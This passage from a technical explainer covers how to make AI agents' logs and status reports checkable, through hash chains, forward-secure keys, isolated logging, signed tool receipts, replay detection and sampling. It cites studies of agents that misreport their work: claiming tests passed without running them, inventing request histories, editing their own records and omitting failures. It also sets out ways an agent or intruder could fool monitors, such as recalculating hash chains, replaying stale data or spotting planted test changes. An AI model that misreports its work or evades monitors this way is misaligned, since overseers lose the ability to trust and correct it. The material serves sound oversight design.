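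Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check a machine's location or accept only processors from an approved list. Intel has specified an endorsement that a data centre can sign to confirm it controls a particular processor. The endorsement is optional, and the Ritual developer reported that the tools for it were not yet available.

How much this matters depends on who holds the machine. An operator who rents servers from a large cloud company mainly faces the risk of a dishonest insider, and planted instructions are probably a greater danger. If a contractor hosts the agent and is paid for uptime, the contractor has physical access and a motive. Attestation from that machine should count for little unless another source confirms it.

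### Chaining the entries

An intruder who can't forge the next heartbeat may still want to change the agent's record of what it has already done. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is a hash function. Suppose the refund agent writes five entries. The four-character hashes are invented for the example (real ones usually have 64 characters).

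| Entry | Time | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:02 | Batch opened | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:00:08 | $40 to customer 881 | 7c1e | a903 |
| 3 | 14:00:17 | $25 to customer 882 | a903 | 41bd |
| 4 | 14:00:26 | $900 to an unknown account | 41bd | e65f |
| 5 | 14:00:33 | $900 to the same account | e65f | 0d72 |

If someone changes entry 4 to "$9 to customer 883", its hash is no longer e65f, and anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. But hashing requires no secret, so an intruder who can write to the whole file can alter entry 4, recalculate its hash, put the new value into entry 5 and recalculate that entry's hash too. The altered chain then passes the same check, so a hash chain stored only where the intruder can write gives no protection against that intruder.

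Signing each entry, or giving it an authentication code, stops an intruder who lacks the key. It doesn't stop one who takes over the agent and finds the key there. Cryptographers deal with this by replacing the key after every entry and erasing the old one, a property called forward security. In a simple version, the agent and the monitor start with a shared secret $k_1$. The agent computes the code for entry $i$ with $k_i$, then calculates

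$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$$

and erases $k_i$. A hash function is easy to compute forwards and infeasible to reverse. An intruder who breaks in at 14:00:36 finds $k_6$, which can authenticate false entries from the sixth onwards. Altering entry 4 would take $k_4$, which no longer exists on the agent's machine. The monitor still has $k_1$, so it can derive every later key and check the whole record.

The monitor could also forge the whole record with $k_1$. If that matters, the agent can use signatures instead. For example, each night it can create a new key pair, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key. Someone who steals the current private key on Wednesday can't forge Tuesday's records, but can alter and re-sign records from earlier on Wednesday. Both versions fail if the old key survives in a backup or a snapshot of the virtual machine.

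### Cutting off the newest entries

Neither chaining nor key replacement protects the end of the record. If the intruder deletes entries 4 and 5, the three that remain have correct hashes and valid codes, because nothing in entry 3 depends on entry 4. The intruder can't write a harmless replacement for entry 4 without $k_4$, but can end the record at entry 3, so that the agent appears to have crashed after paying customer 882.

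The monitor can prevent most of this if each heartbeat carries the number of entries and the latest hash. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, it receives:

| Heartbeat | Entries | Latest hash |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:10 | 2 | a903 |
| 14:00:20 | 3 | 41bd |
| 14:00:30 | 4 | e65f |

A record that ends at entry 3 now contradicts the heartbeat of 14:00:30. The intruder who arrived at 14:00:36 can remove only entry 5, which the agent wrote after that heartbeat, so the first $900 payment stays in the record.

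The loss is limited to one interval only if the heartbeats arrive. If an accomplice on the network had blocked the 14:00:30 heartbeat, the monitor's last value would be three entries, and both large payments could disappear. The 25-second timeout would trigger the alarm at 14:00:45. An auditor should treat all records after the last heartbeat received as possibly incomplete.

The monitor also has to keep the earlier values. Suppose the agent uses one fixed key, and an intruder rewrites entries 4 and 5, then sends a heartbeat with a count of five and the new hash. The count has risen as expected, and if the monitor has overwritten the earlier hash, e65f, it has nothing to compare with the rewritten entry 4. A day of hashes and counts takes about 350 kilobytes at 40 bytes each, so there is little reason to discard them. If several parties receive heartbeats, they need to compare hashes, because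 an agent could show them different records.

### AIVS, a format for session records

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft, applies hash chains to AI agents. The 4 September version on the IETF's site describes an archive that records one session, such as a run of visits to web pages. The archive contains the log, a signature, the public key, a summary file and a short program that checks the rest offline. The draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and it expires in March 2027 unless Stone renews it. The web standards body W3C hosts a discussion group that takes an earlier version as its starting point (*Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, W3C). In May 2026 Newton, who chairs the group with Stone, wrote that it had not yet agreed on an archive format.

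Offline checking is useful because the operator, a customer and a court could all check a record without relying on a company's server. In the draft's chain, however, the hash of each row covers only the row's number, the session, the type of action, the tool, the cost, the time and the previous hash. It leaves out the action's inputs, outputs and error message, which matter most. Anyone could change "$900" to "$9" in a record of the refund agent, or delete the error from a failed payment, and every hash would still match.

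Stone left these fields out deliberately, so that programs can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. Hashing each field separately would also allow this. The program could remove the passwords, put a hash of the remaining text into the chain, and later keep only the beginning of the text. Leaving the fields out also contradicts the draft's claim that storing JavaScript code proves exactly what ran. The code and its hash are both in the unprotected input field, so an intruder can replace them together.

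A more serious gap is that the checking procedure, as written, never compares the log's rows with the hash the agent signed. Stone defines this "chain hash" as a hash calculated from the hashes of all the rows. The first check recalculates each row, and the second verifies the signature on the chain hash stored in the signature file, but neither recalculates the chain hash from the rows. If someone deletes the last two of five rows, the first check passes on the remaining three and the second passes on the untouched signature. Both checks also pass if someone replaces the entire log with an invented one. The draft should close the gap by requiring the checker to recalculate the chain hash and compare it with the signed one.

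Signatures are optional. Without them, the chain shows tampering, as Stone writes, but only if the tamperer doesn't recalculate the hashes. The archive also contains the public key and the checking program, so a forger can replace both. Recipients need to get the key from another source, and they can download the checking program separately.

Stone also acknowledges that the times come from the agent's own clock, and that an agent that controls its own logging can invent a consistent session from the start. For important uses, Stone recommends a logger isolated from the agent. Under the draft, the private key is kept in a file that only its owner may read, but an agent running under the owner's account can read it too.

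A smaller format, AIVS-Micro, is meant for continuous monitoring. Each signed record contains a web address, a hash of the page, the time, a hash of the scanning program and a note of where the scan ran. Stone puts the record's size at about 200 bytes, though the two hashes and the signature alone take up 238. The record contains no nonce, so if a page won't change, an agent can sign records today for next week's scans of it.

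### Records the agent can't reach

Researchers reported in 2026 that AI agents able to edit their own records sometimes do so. The direct remedy is to collect those records where the agents cannot access them.

*Heimdall* (Chandrasekar and Actis, 2026) describes a commercial system of this kind for testing high-risk agents. Straiker, the security company that employs both authors, sells it. The agent works inside a virtual machine, and components outside that machine record its activity, including the agent's network connections, its use of credentials, and when the virtual machine starts and stops. The machine that runs the agent holds neither the keys that create credentials nor the password to the main store of evidence.

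Each record identifies the test run and the component that produced it, and includes a sequence number or similar data that reveals missing or reordered records. The collector has a schedule of which components should report and how often. If a required component stops reporting, the system stops the test, preserves the evidence and alerts a person. Chandrasekar and Actis say they test this by interrupting sensors and creating contradictions between the agent's account and the outside records. They give no results from these tests, so their description shows only how the product is meant to work.

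Stopping at the first missing sensor suits a test that can restart the next day. A business may not accept this for an agent that serves customers, and would then have to choose which missing sensors justify stopping the agent. If the agent handles refunds, for example, the business could suspend payments and let it keep answering questions.

Outside records are incomplete too. A router can show that the refund agent connected to the payment service at 14:00:26, but if the connection is encrypted, it can't show whether the agent sent $9 or $900. The operator can get the amount from a gateway that reads the requests or from the payment provider's transaction records. These can show that $900 went to an unknown account, but not whether the agent misread an order, followed a planted instruction or had a bug. An investigator still needs the agent's own log to determine that.

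## Status reports that carry the data behind them

An operator usually has to decide whether to believe a status report when it arrives, whereas an investigator can read the agent's log after something has gone wrong. Suppose a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and edits software, has fixed a bug in the refund program and reports "tests pass". The monitor can't check this claim because the message contains only a verdict.

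A status report can include, alongside its verdict, the measurements and the rule that turns them into a verdict. If the report reads "212 passed, 0 failed, 3 skipped" and the rule is "no failures and no skipped tests", the monitor can work out that the verdict should be "fail". The monitor no longer relies on the agent's judgement, although it still needs the numbers to be accurate.

The operator should set the rule before the work starts, in what some designs call a completion contract. If the agent chooses the rule afterwards, it can pick one that its results already meet.

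### One test report, field by field

Suppose the monitor sends the nonce 5d81 at 14:02:00 and the coding agent answers with six fields.

| Field | Value | Error it exposes | False report that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | 9f3c, a hash of the project's files | The agent tested one version and submitted another | The tests pass only because of a library on the agent's machine |
| Command | run-tests --all | The agent ran only the tests closest to its change | A settings file tells the test program to ignore the slow tests |
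| Exit code | 0 | The test program signalled a failure and the agent called it a pass | The 0 comes from a different program |
| Output | 212 passed, 0 failed, 3 skipped | Some tests did not run | The agent typed the text itself |
| Start and end | 14:02:08 to 14:02:50 | The run ended before the last edit, or took one second instead of forty | The agent made up plausible times |
| Nonce | 5d81 | The agent sent yesterday's report again | The agent put yesterday's output into a new report |

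When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 normally means success. This code can mislead even when the agent is honest. Agents often shorten long output by passing it to a second program that prints only the last few lines. By default, a Unix command line then returns the second program's exit code, which is 0 even if tests failed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of how coding agents end their work, therefore checks how the agent combined its commands before counting a test run as successful. It also excludes tests the agent wrote.

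The version hash is useful only if the test program records it when the run starts. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their actions. The records contradicted six reports on newly built agents. In four of these, the builder claimed that code worked or had been verified, but the code or the relevant part of it had never run in its final form. A hash recorded at the start of the last test run would have differed from the hash of the submitted files.

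A status report's verdict can be wrong even when every field is accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start, using a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The paper suggests a narrower report: "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms." It also recommends that agents list the checks they have not yet done. A rule can enforce such checks by requiring, for example, a start with the real client, which a test with a mock can't satisfy.

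Facts and verdicts can also go wrong separately. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports a study of 13 tasks in which correct facts did not always lead to the requested verdict. In another of Gao's studies, all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others exceeded their authorised scope. A monitor that compared only the verdicts would have accepted all 27 of these flawed responses.

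### Answers that come with a proof

For some problems, a program can supply data that proves its answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, survey more than a dozen examples and set out a theory of them. An ordinary program takes an input $x$ and returns an answer $y$, and the user usually can't tell whether a bug has affected it. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness $w$. A separate program, the checker, takes all three and accepts only if the witness proves the answer:

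$$W(x, y, w) \Rightarrow \psi(x, y)$$

Here $W$ means that the checker accepts, and $\psi$ means that $y$ is a correct answer for $x$. The checker has to be easy to run, and it has to be easy to understand why a valid witness proves that the answer is correct. The user then doesn't have to trust or even understand the program that found the answer.

Suppose the coding agent has to divide five tests, A to E, between two machines. The pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E can't share a machine because both tests in each pair need the same network port. The agent answers that a division exists and gives one as the witness, with A, C and E on machine 1 and B and D on machine 2. The checker goes through the four pairs and confirms that the tests in each are on different machines.

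If E and A also conflict, the agent answers that no division exists and gives the loop A–B–C–D–E–A as its witness. Each step of the loop has to switch machines, so after five switches A would have to be on both. Any loop with an odd number of conflicts leads to the same contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the five conflicts exist, that they form a closed loop, and that five is odd. It doesn't need the harder theorem that every impossible case contains such a loop.

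Mathematicians call this two-colouring a graph, with tests as points, conflicts as lines and machines as colours. Producing the witness takes almost no extra computation. The algorithm colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, and records which neighbour led it to each point. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the algorithm uses these records to trace a path from each end back to the starting point. The two paths and the line together contain an odd loop.

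The checker needs its own copy of the conflicts. If the agent supplies them, it can leave out E–A, and the checker will accept a division that doesn't work. A witness proves that an answer is right for one input, so someone still has to confirm that the input was the right one.

Some witnesses also depend on an assumption about the input. To show that a number is missing from a sorted list, a program can point to two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger, and the checker looks only at those two. If the list is not sorted, the number could be elsewhere in it, and the checker would have to go through the whole list to rule that out. The refund agent could use this method to show that it never made payment 7731, but only if the payment list is sorted.

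### Why most agent tasks have no witness

A witness requires an exact definition of a correct answer. "Divide these tests between two machines" has one, but "fix the refund bug" and "write a fair summary of the complaint" usually don't. Other claims depend on facts outside the data. For example, no calculation can show that customer 882 sent the shoes back.

Claims that something is absent are also hard to back with a witness. One input that makes the program pay twice is a witness that it has a bug, but the 212 passing tests don't prove that it has none, because an untested input might still fail.

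McConnell and colleagues reject using an ordinary program's complete log as the witness for its answer. A checker can confirm that the log records the program's steps, but can't conclude that the answer is right unless someone proves the program correct. An AI agent's transcript has the same weakness, since it shows what the agent did but not whether those were the right steps. A witness also saves no work if the checker has to solve the whole problem again.

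McConnell and colleagues show that, in theory, any deterministic program that accepts every input can produce witnesses without becoming much slower, if someone has formally proved the program correct. The proof becomes part of the witness. Nobody has such a proof for an agent whose steps come from a language model.

Even for ordinary programs, some tasks have no certifying algorithm. One is running any program that is guaranteed to stop and returning its result. An ordinary algorithm can just run the program, but a certifying algorithm has to finish even when the guarantee is false. No algorithm can do that for every program, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

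Parts of an agent's work can still have witnesses. The coding agent can supply an order that made the old program pay twice and that the new one handles correctly. The monitor can run both versions on that order to confirm this. The test proves that one case was broken and now works, which is stronger evidence than a bare report of "bug fixed", but it doesn't prove that the bug is fixed in every case.

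### Who produced the data

When there is no witness, a report's strength depends mainly on who made the measurements. The table lists the sources from weakest to strongest.

| Source of the test result | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies it into the report | A wrong verdict drawn from the stated numbers | Any of the numbers |
| The program that ran the tests signs it | Numbers that the agent invented or changed | The choice of tests, or the signing program itself |
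| The monitor runs the tests again | A false result for this version of the code | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Someone outside observes the effect | A fix that passes the tests but fails in use | Effects that the observer doesn't record |

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes NabaOS, a system that uses signed measurements for AI agents. The language model requests a tool call, and the runtime, the ordinary program around the model, carries it out. The runtime then writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, and an authentication code computed over all of these. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't write a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

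The receipt also contains the number of results, some facts from the output (such as an email's sender and subject) and the duration. The authentication code in the published format doesn't cover these directly, so anyone who can edit a stored receipt could change "3 results" to "0 results" and the code would still verify. A monitor should therefore check the full output against its hash and take the number from there. As with any authentication code, the monitor could also forge receipts, unless the runtime used a digital signature instead.

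Receipts prove little if the agent can run commands that read the signing key. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) requires signing outside the agent's process and removes the signing keys from the settings it passes to the tools. Its receipts also distinguish a call that the system rejected before running it from one that ran and failed. The agent can safely correct and repeat a rejected refund request, but one that ran and failed may have moved the money before the error occurred. Attestation can strengthen either design by showing which version of the signing program was loaded.

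A monitor that reruns the tests on its own machine doesn't need the agent's numbers. But *Knowing When to Stop* points out that a later pass can't establish what the agent verified during its original run. The tests may pass even if the agent falsely claimed to have run them. An operator who only wants working code can ignore the difference, but it matters when deciding whether to trust the agent with work that nobody will recheck. A signed record of the original run is therefore better evidence of what the agent did than a repeat. Many actions, such as sending a refund, also can't be repeated just to check them.

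Outside observation covers those cases. The payment provider's list shows which refunds went out, whatever the agent reported. The observer should check the final state as well as the list of actions. *AgentSWE* notes that a completed entry in a log of effects doesn't show that the workspace reached its intended state.

### Data left out

Genuine, signed data can mislead if the agent chooses which results to send. Suppose a faulty program passes its tests only 20% of the time because the result depends on timing. If the agent runs the tests ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The agent can then send only the receipt for a passing run, and every field in it will be true. To prevent this, the test program can number its runs so that the monitor can request the missing ones.

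Shortened output can have the same effect even when the agent doesn't intend it. In another case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent reduced the output of a linter, a program that searches code for likely mistakes, to "Checked 236 files in 144ms." That line doesn't show whether the linter found any mistakes.

Missing data is most dangerous when a status rule treats it as a sign of health. Telegraf, a program that collects measurements from computers, can send heartbeats that include a status computed from rules. A sample rule in InfluxData's manual page *Set agent statuses* gives the status "ok" if the numbers of logged errors and warnings are both zero. Telegraf counts these only if the operator has set the heartbeat to include "logs" or "statistics". If the heartbeat includes only "status", both counts stay at zero, and InfluxData warns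 that this can report a healthy status for an unhealthy agent.

The same example has another gap, which the manual doesn't mention. Its rules are "fail" for more than ten errors, "warn" for any error, and "ok" for no errors and no warnings. A program with a hundred warnings and no errors matches none of these rules, so it gets the default status, which the example sets to "ok".

The order of the rules can also hide errors. According to InfluxData's *Agent status evaluation*, the first true rule decides the status, and Telegraf checks "ok" first unless the operator changes the order. The sample configuration on that page reports "ok" whenever any measurements are flowing. Telegraf therefore never reaches the "fail" rule for a program that has logged 500 errors but is still producing measurements, and reports it as "ok".

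An operator can fix these mistakes by testing for failure first, setting the default to "undefined" and making sure the log counters are on. A monitor that receives only "ok" cannot detect them. If each heartbeat also carried the counters and the rules, the monitor could mark a counter that nobody collected as "unknown" instead of zero, and fail closed.

Receipts also can't support a claim that the agent found nothing. wshoffner.dev's *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* describes an experiment in which 78 agents tried to find and use a formatting service on a company's website. In one round the service had an unusual address, and five of the eight agents reported that the site had no such service, although it was working. An operator who might act on such a report needs to know which addresses the agent tried. The developer argues that failures need no checking because they come without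 a proof of success, which is reasonable when the purpose is to count successes.

### Invented data

The same experiment shows how to catch invented successes. The service signed every successful response and its time with a key the agents couldn't access. For each claimed success, the developer checked that the signature was valid, that the time fell within that round, and that no other agent had submitted the same signature. All 53 successes in the final count passed these checks.

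In one of those successes, the agent invented its request history. It listed a single request, although the task required one to find the service and another to use it. The signature proved that the call had happened, but it didn't cover the agent's account of the steps leading up to it. Some agents damaged the response when they copied it into their reports, but the developer could still confirm from the signature that the call had succeeded.

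Monitors can search for invented claims automatically. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares a coding agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claims that tests pass without having run any. It uses counts and fixed lists of phrases, so no second language model has to judge the text. *Epistemic Guard* checks the reply before it reaches the user, and each claim that the agent changed something must match a receipt from the current turn.

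Such matching is imperfect because people and models can describe the same action in many ways. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* finds that claim checks miss some false claims and raise false alarms, and recommends using them to support human review. A match also doesn't show that the evidence is sufficient. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports the integrity of the receipts separately from whether their content supports the claim. A monitor's display should do the same, because people can easily read a green tick beside a valid signature as confirmation that the claim is true.

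### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Old data is harder to recognise than invented data because it was once true. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges separated uranium gas. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that an early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that handled valves and pressure sensors. The software recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds, then replayed the recording in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The control room's screens and alarm software received normal readings throughout. The plant's own control program kept running on the false values, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

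A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges, in one sequence from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute. Langner found that it suspended the control program, which normally updated the speed values in the controller's memory. Any display that read this memory would have kept showing the last normal speed, so this version didn't need to play back recordings, although many accounts claim that it did. Old data can therefore reach a monitor simply because a program stops updating a value. Each measurement needs a timestamp for when it was taken, separate from the time of the message.

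Neither signatures nor nonces would have exposed these attacks, because the controller would have signed the old values in new messages.

### Testing a system with random inputs

Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares attacks that repeat sensor readings to burglaries in which intruders play back old security video. A guard who suspects this could switch a light on and off at random and check whether the picture changes. Mo and Sinopoli proposed the same kind of test for control systems in 2009, and Liu, Mo and Johansson explain the mathematics in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*.

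The controller adds a small random amount, with an average of zero, to each command. A model of the system uses the actual commands to predict the next sensor readings. The detector then adds up the prediction errors over the last $T$ steps:

$$g_k = \sum_{i=k-T+1}^{k} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^{\top}\, \mathcal{P}^{-1} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $y_i$ contains the readings at step $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the predictions, and $\mathcal{P}$ the normal variances and covariances of the errors. With a single sensor, each term is the squared error divided by its normal variance, so it averages 1. The detector raises an alarm when $g_k$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$.

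With $m$ sensors and no attack, $g_k$ averages $mT$. During a long replay, the recorded readings contain responses to old random inputs, but the predictions use the new ones. The average then rises towards

$$mT + 2T\,\mathrm{tr}(C^{\top} \mathcal{P}^{-1} C\, \mathcal{U})$$

where $C$ describes how the sensors reflect the system's state, and $\mathcal{U}$ is proportional to the variance of the random inputs. The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

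With one sensor and a window of ten steps, $g_k$ averages 10 when there is no attack, and a threshold of 23.2 gives a false alarm in 1% of windows. If the random inputs are strong enough to make the trace equal to 1, the average during a replay is 30, which is above the threshold. Without random inputs, a replay eventually triggers the alarm no more often than normal operation does, provided the system is one where past prediction errors die out.

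The random inputs make control slightly less accurate. Both the loss of accuracy and the extra signal during a replay are proportional to the variance of the inputs, so the designer has to choose how much accuracy to give up for a stronger signal.

*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro, 2016) showed a more basic limit of the test, which is that it fails against attackers who can work out the model of the system and calculate how the readings should respond. Stuxnet's makers might have been able to do this, since their code sat between the control program and the equipment, and Langner concludes that they knew the plant in detail. The test would probably have exposed a 21-second loop of recorded readings if it ran on an uninfected machine, but the makers could have replaced the loop with a simulation.

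A monitor can check a coding agent in a similar way. Just before a run, it can change the program under test so that one randomly chosen test must fail. If the report still shows that test passing, the output is old or invented. Here too, the agent could read the change and edit old output to match. The monitor can make this harder by hiding several changes among hundreds of files, though an agent that searches for recent edits may still find them.

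### Checking a random sample

A monitor with 10,000 refund records a day can't investigate every one, but it can investigate a random sample. If a share $p$ of the records is false and the monitor draws $n$ of them independently, the chance that it finds at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one false record. This chance hardly depends on the total number of records, so 300 samples work about as well for a million refunds as for 10,000.

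Storage customers use the same arithmetic to check whether a company still holds their files. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that if a server has damaged 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, a request for 460 random blocks has a more than 99% chance of revealing the damage.

Sampling often misses rare errors. If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including a false one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 records. If only one of the 10,000 refunds is false, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, even if that refund was for $50,000. Ateniese and colleagues handle small losses by storing extra data from which the owner can rebuild missing blocks. Extra data can't reverse a payment to the wrong account, so the operator should check every large refund and sample only the small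 ones.

The 95% chance also depends on the investigator recognising every false record in the sample. If the investigator recognises only 60% of them, the chance falls to 84%, and the monitor needs to sample about 500 records to bring it back to 95%.

The agent must commit to its records before it learns which ones the monitor will choose, which it can do by sending a hash of the complete list. Otherwise, it can correct the 300 sampled records and leave the rest. The monitor should also draw its sample from the payment provider's list, because a sample of the agent's own list can't include a refund that the agent left out.

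### Privacy, volume and the cost of checking

The data that makes a report checkable may include customers' names, account numbers or passwords. *Actions with Receipts* warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content and recommends limiting who can read them, how much they collect and how long they keep it. The Agent Status Protocol avoids the risk by banning content from its messages, so a monitor can't recompute a verdict from them.

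As a compromise, the agent can send only a hash of the test output. The monitor can store the hash and request the text later, and any change to the text will show. Until then, the monitor can't work out the verdict. A hash also doesn't hide a short value such as a refund amount, because anyone can hash all 100,000 amounts from $0.01 to $1,000.00 and see which one matches. The agent can prevent this by adding a long random value to the amount before hashing, and revealing that random value only to someone who is allowed to check.

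Data volume is easier to control. If every ten-second heartbeat carried 50 kilobytes of test output, one agent would send 432 megabytes a day. Instead, the heartbeat can carry a hash of the output, with the full output kept in a store that the agent can't later alter. The monitor then retrieves only the output it is going to check.

The work of checking varies far more. For two-colouring, checking the witness takes negligible time compared with finding it. According to McConnell and colleagues, a certified answer to whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines takes two to ten times as much total work as an ordinary one. In experiments by Ateniese and colleagues, sampling reduced the time to verify a 64-megabyte file from 1.8 to 0.4 seconds.

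Rerunning the coding agent's tests takes forty seconds of computer time, so the monitor may as well do it before every installation. Checking whether a customer returned a pair of shoes may take an employee ten minutes. At that rate, checking 300 samples a day would occupy about six full-time employees, and an operator whose refunds are small might reasonably check only 300 a month.

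## How accurately AI agents report their own status

An agent's reports need more checking the more often they are wrong. Five studies from 2026 compared AI agents' reports with evidence from outside those reports. Accuracy varied from under 10% to 100%, depending on the model, the stage of the task and what the agent had to report.

A self-report, meaning a status report written by the agent it describes, can mislead in at least four ways:

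- **Omission:** the refund agent reports 370 payments and leaves out the 30 that failed.
- **Overconfidence:** it reports that all 400 customers have their money, when it knows only that the payment service accepted the requests.
- **Stale observation:** it correctly saw a payment go through at 14:00 and still reports it as paid at 14:20, after the bank has returned it.
- **Knowing falsehood:** it has read that 30 payments failed and reports 400 successes anyway.

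Comparing an agent's report with a full, timestamped record can expose omissions, overconfidence and stale observations. It is much harder to prove that the agent knowingly reported something false, because a log records what text the agent received but not what the model took to be true.

### Accuracy at different stages of a task

Many agent frameworks, the programs that run a language model in a loop, use the model's own signals to help decide whether to continue or stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a failure in a task that required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the task done, and the framework stopped.

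Researchers tested agents' reports of their own status on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers of a telephone company or a shop. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work remains, or completed. To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and checked its state. Before the agent makes its first change, the state is the same whether it is still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either label.

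The table gives the share of correct labels for four OpenAI models on the telephone tasks.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6 to 99.4% | 5.8 to 11.5% | 87.3 to 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The two newer models often put their labels inside a formatting wrapper that the scoring program rejected. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% at every stage when the wrapper was left on. The higher figures, scored with the wrapper removed, are a better measure of what the model could report, but an operator whose software accepts only the plain label would get the 0%.

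Most of the mid-task errors understated progress. For the five models that were weakest mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest marked the task complete too early. Understating progress can also cause harm, for example if an operator trusts the label and restarts a batch of refunds that is already half paid.

Asking the same agent again is a weak check because wrong reports tended to occur in the same runs. For the three models whose accuracy fell most during a task, every mid-task report was wrong in 44 to 67% of the runs that had at least two such reports.

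GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, by contrast, were less accurate after completing a task (48 to 64%) than during it (74 to 100%), and every wrong label after completion named an earlier stage. They may have read "completed" as "the customer's problem is solved". Accuracy differed when the task ended in a transfer to a human, and when the customer had not yet said the problem was fixed. Wang and colleagues treat this as an association, not an established cause.

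These figures leave out four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telephone tasks, because those four gave a label at no more than about 10% of the points where one was due. Claude Opus 5 ran only part of the set. Label accuracy did not always match task success, since one GPT-5.5 run succeeded although both of its mid-task labels were wrong.

### Reports that never arrive

The researchers can't choose when a report is due in a natural conversation, so they wrote a second test, StageIF, with 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. Each scenario tests the model at five fixed points, using a prepared history. At four points the model must report its stage, and at the fifth it must call a tool without reporting.

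Six of the seven models in the main comparison did significantly worse at the three earlier reporting points than at the final one, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The model with the largest gap reported correctly 97.4% of the time at the final point and 8.2% at the earlier ones. The models in this test mostly failed by leaving the report out or calling the next tool instead, and wrong labels were a minor problem. In both tests, many models reported poorly mid-task, but they failed in different ways.

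Telling the model the correct stage generally didn't close the gap, and a reminder at the end of the prompt raised accuracy by at most 9.3 points. Most models also failed to stop reporting when the task ended. An operator can keep reports from being skipped by having the ordinary program around the model send them, as with progress counters, but that program still needs a reliable source for the stage.

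### What reports leave out

A report can arrive on time and contain no false statements, yet omit what a supervisor needs to know. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost this way. Coding agents worked on 37 real software problems in four phases: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risks. After each phase, the researchers extracted facts from the full record of the work and turned them into questions. A language model then answered the same questions from different material.

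| Material the model could read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything that had appeared in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the work | 92.7% |

The difference between the reports and the full record was 40.7 points over 4,799 questions. It was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the fix worked. In one case, the agent had noticed that changing a password with certain custom user accounts could cause a server error on the user's other device instead of a normal logout, but its progress reports did not convey this.

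A report is supposed to be shorter than the record, so it normally omits some facts. Two language models classified 187 sampled questions by whether they were relevant to a supervisor's decisions. Among the 125 that both classified as relevant, the gap was still 36.1 points. No human supervisors judged relevance, so the relevance of the missing facts is less certain than their number.

The questions also favour the full record, because they came from it and the researchers dropped any that couldn't be answered from it at least in part. Dropping those questions changed the gap by only about half a point. The gap was similar, from 39 to 49 points, with three programs for running coding agents.

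Reports often mentioned the right subject but gave too little detail. One report referred to a test with a fake database program but didn't identify the two scripts involved or explain what each did. Two human annotators estimated that such incomplete mentions accounted for 55% and 59% of the lost information, and complete omissions for 42% and 34%. When the researchers added a bare mention of a missing fact to a report, the reader's answers didn't measurably improve. Adding evidence improved them by about 19 points more than the bare mention did, although the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence.

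Length explains only part of the loss. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at the same total length, accuracy rose by about eight points.

Asking the agents directly may be a better remedy. When the researchers questioned the working agents in a side copy of the session, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. An operator could ask the refund agent which payments failed and what it hasn't checked, instead of waiting for it to report them. This helps only with problems the operator can think to ask about, and the password error was not an obvious one.

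### Claims that go beyond the evidence

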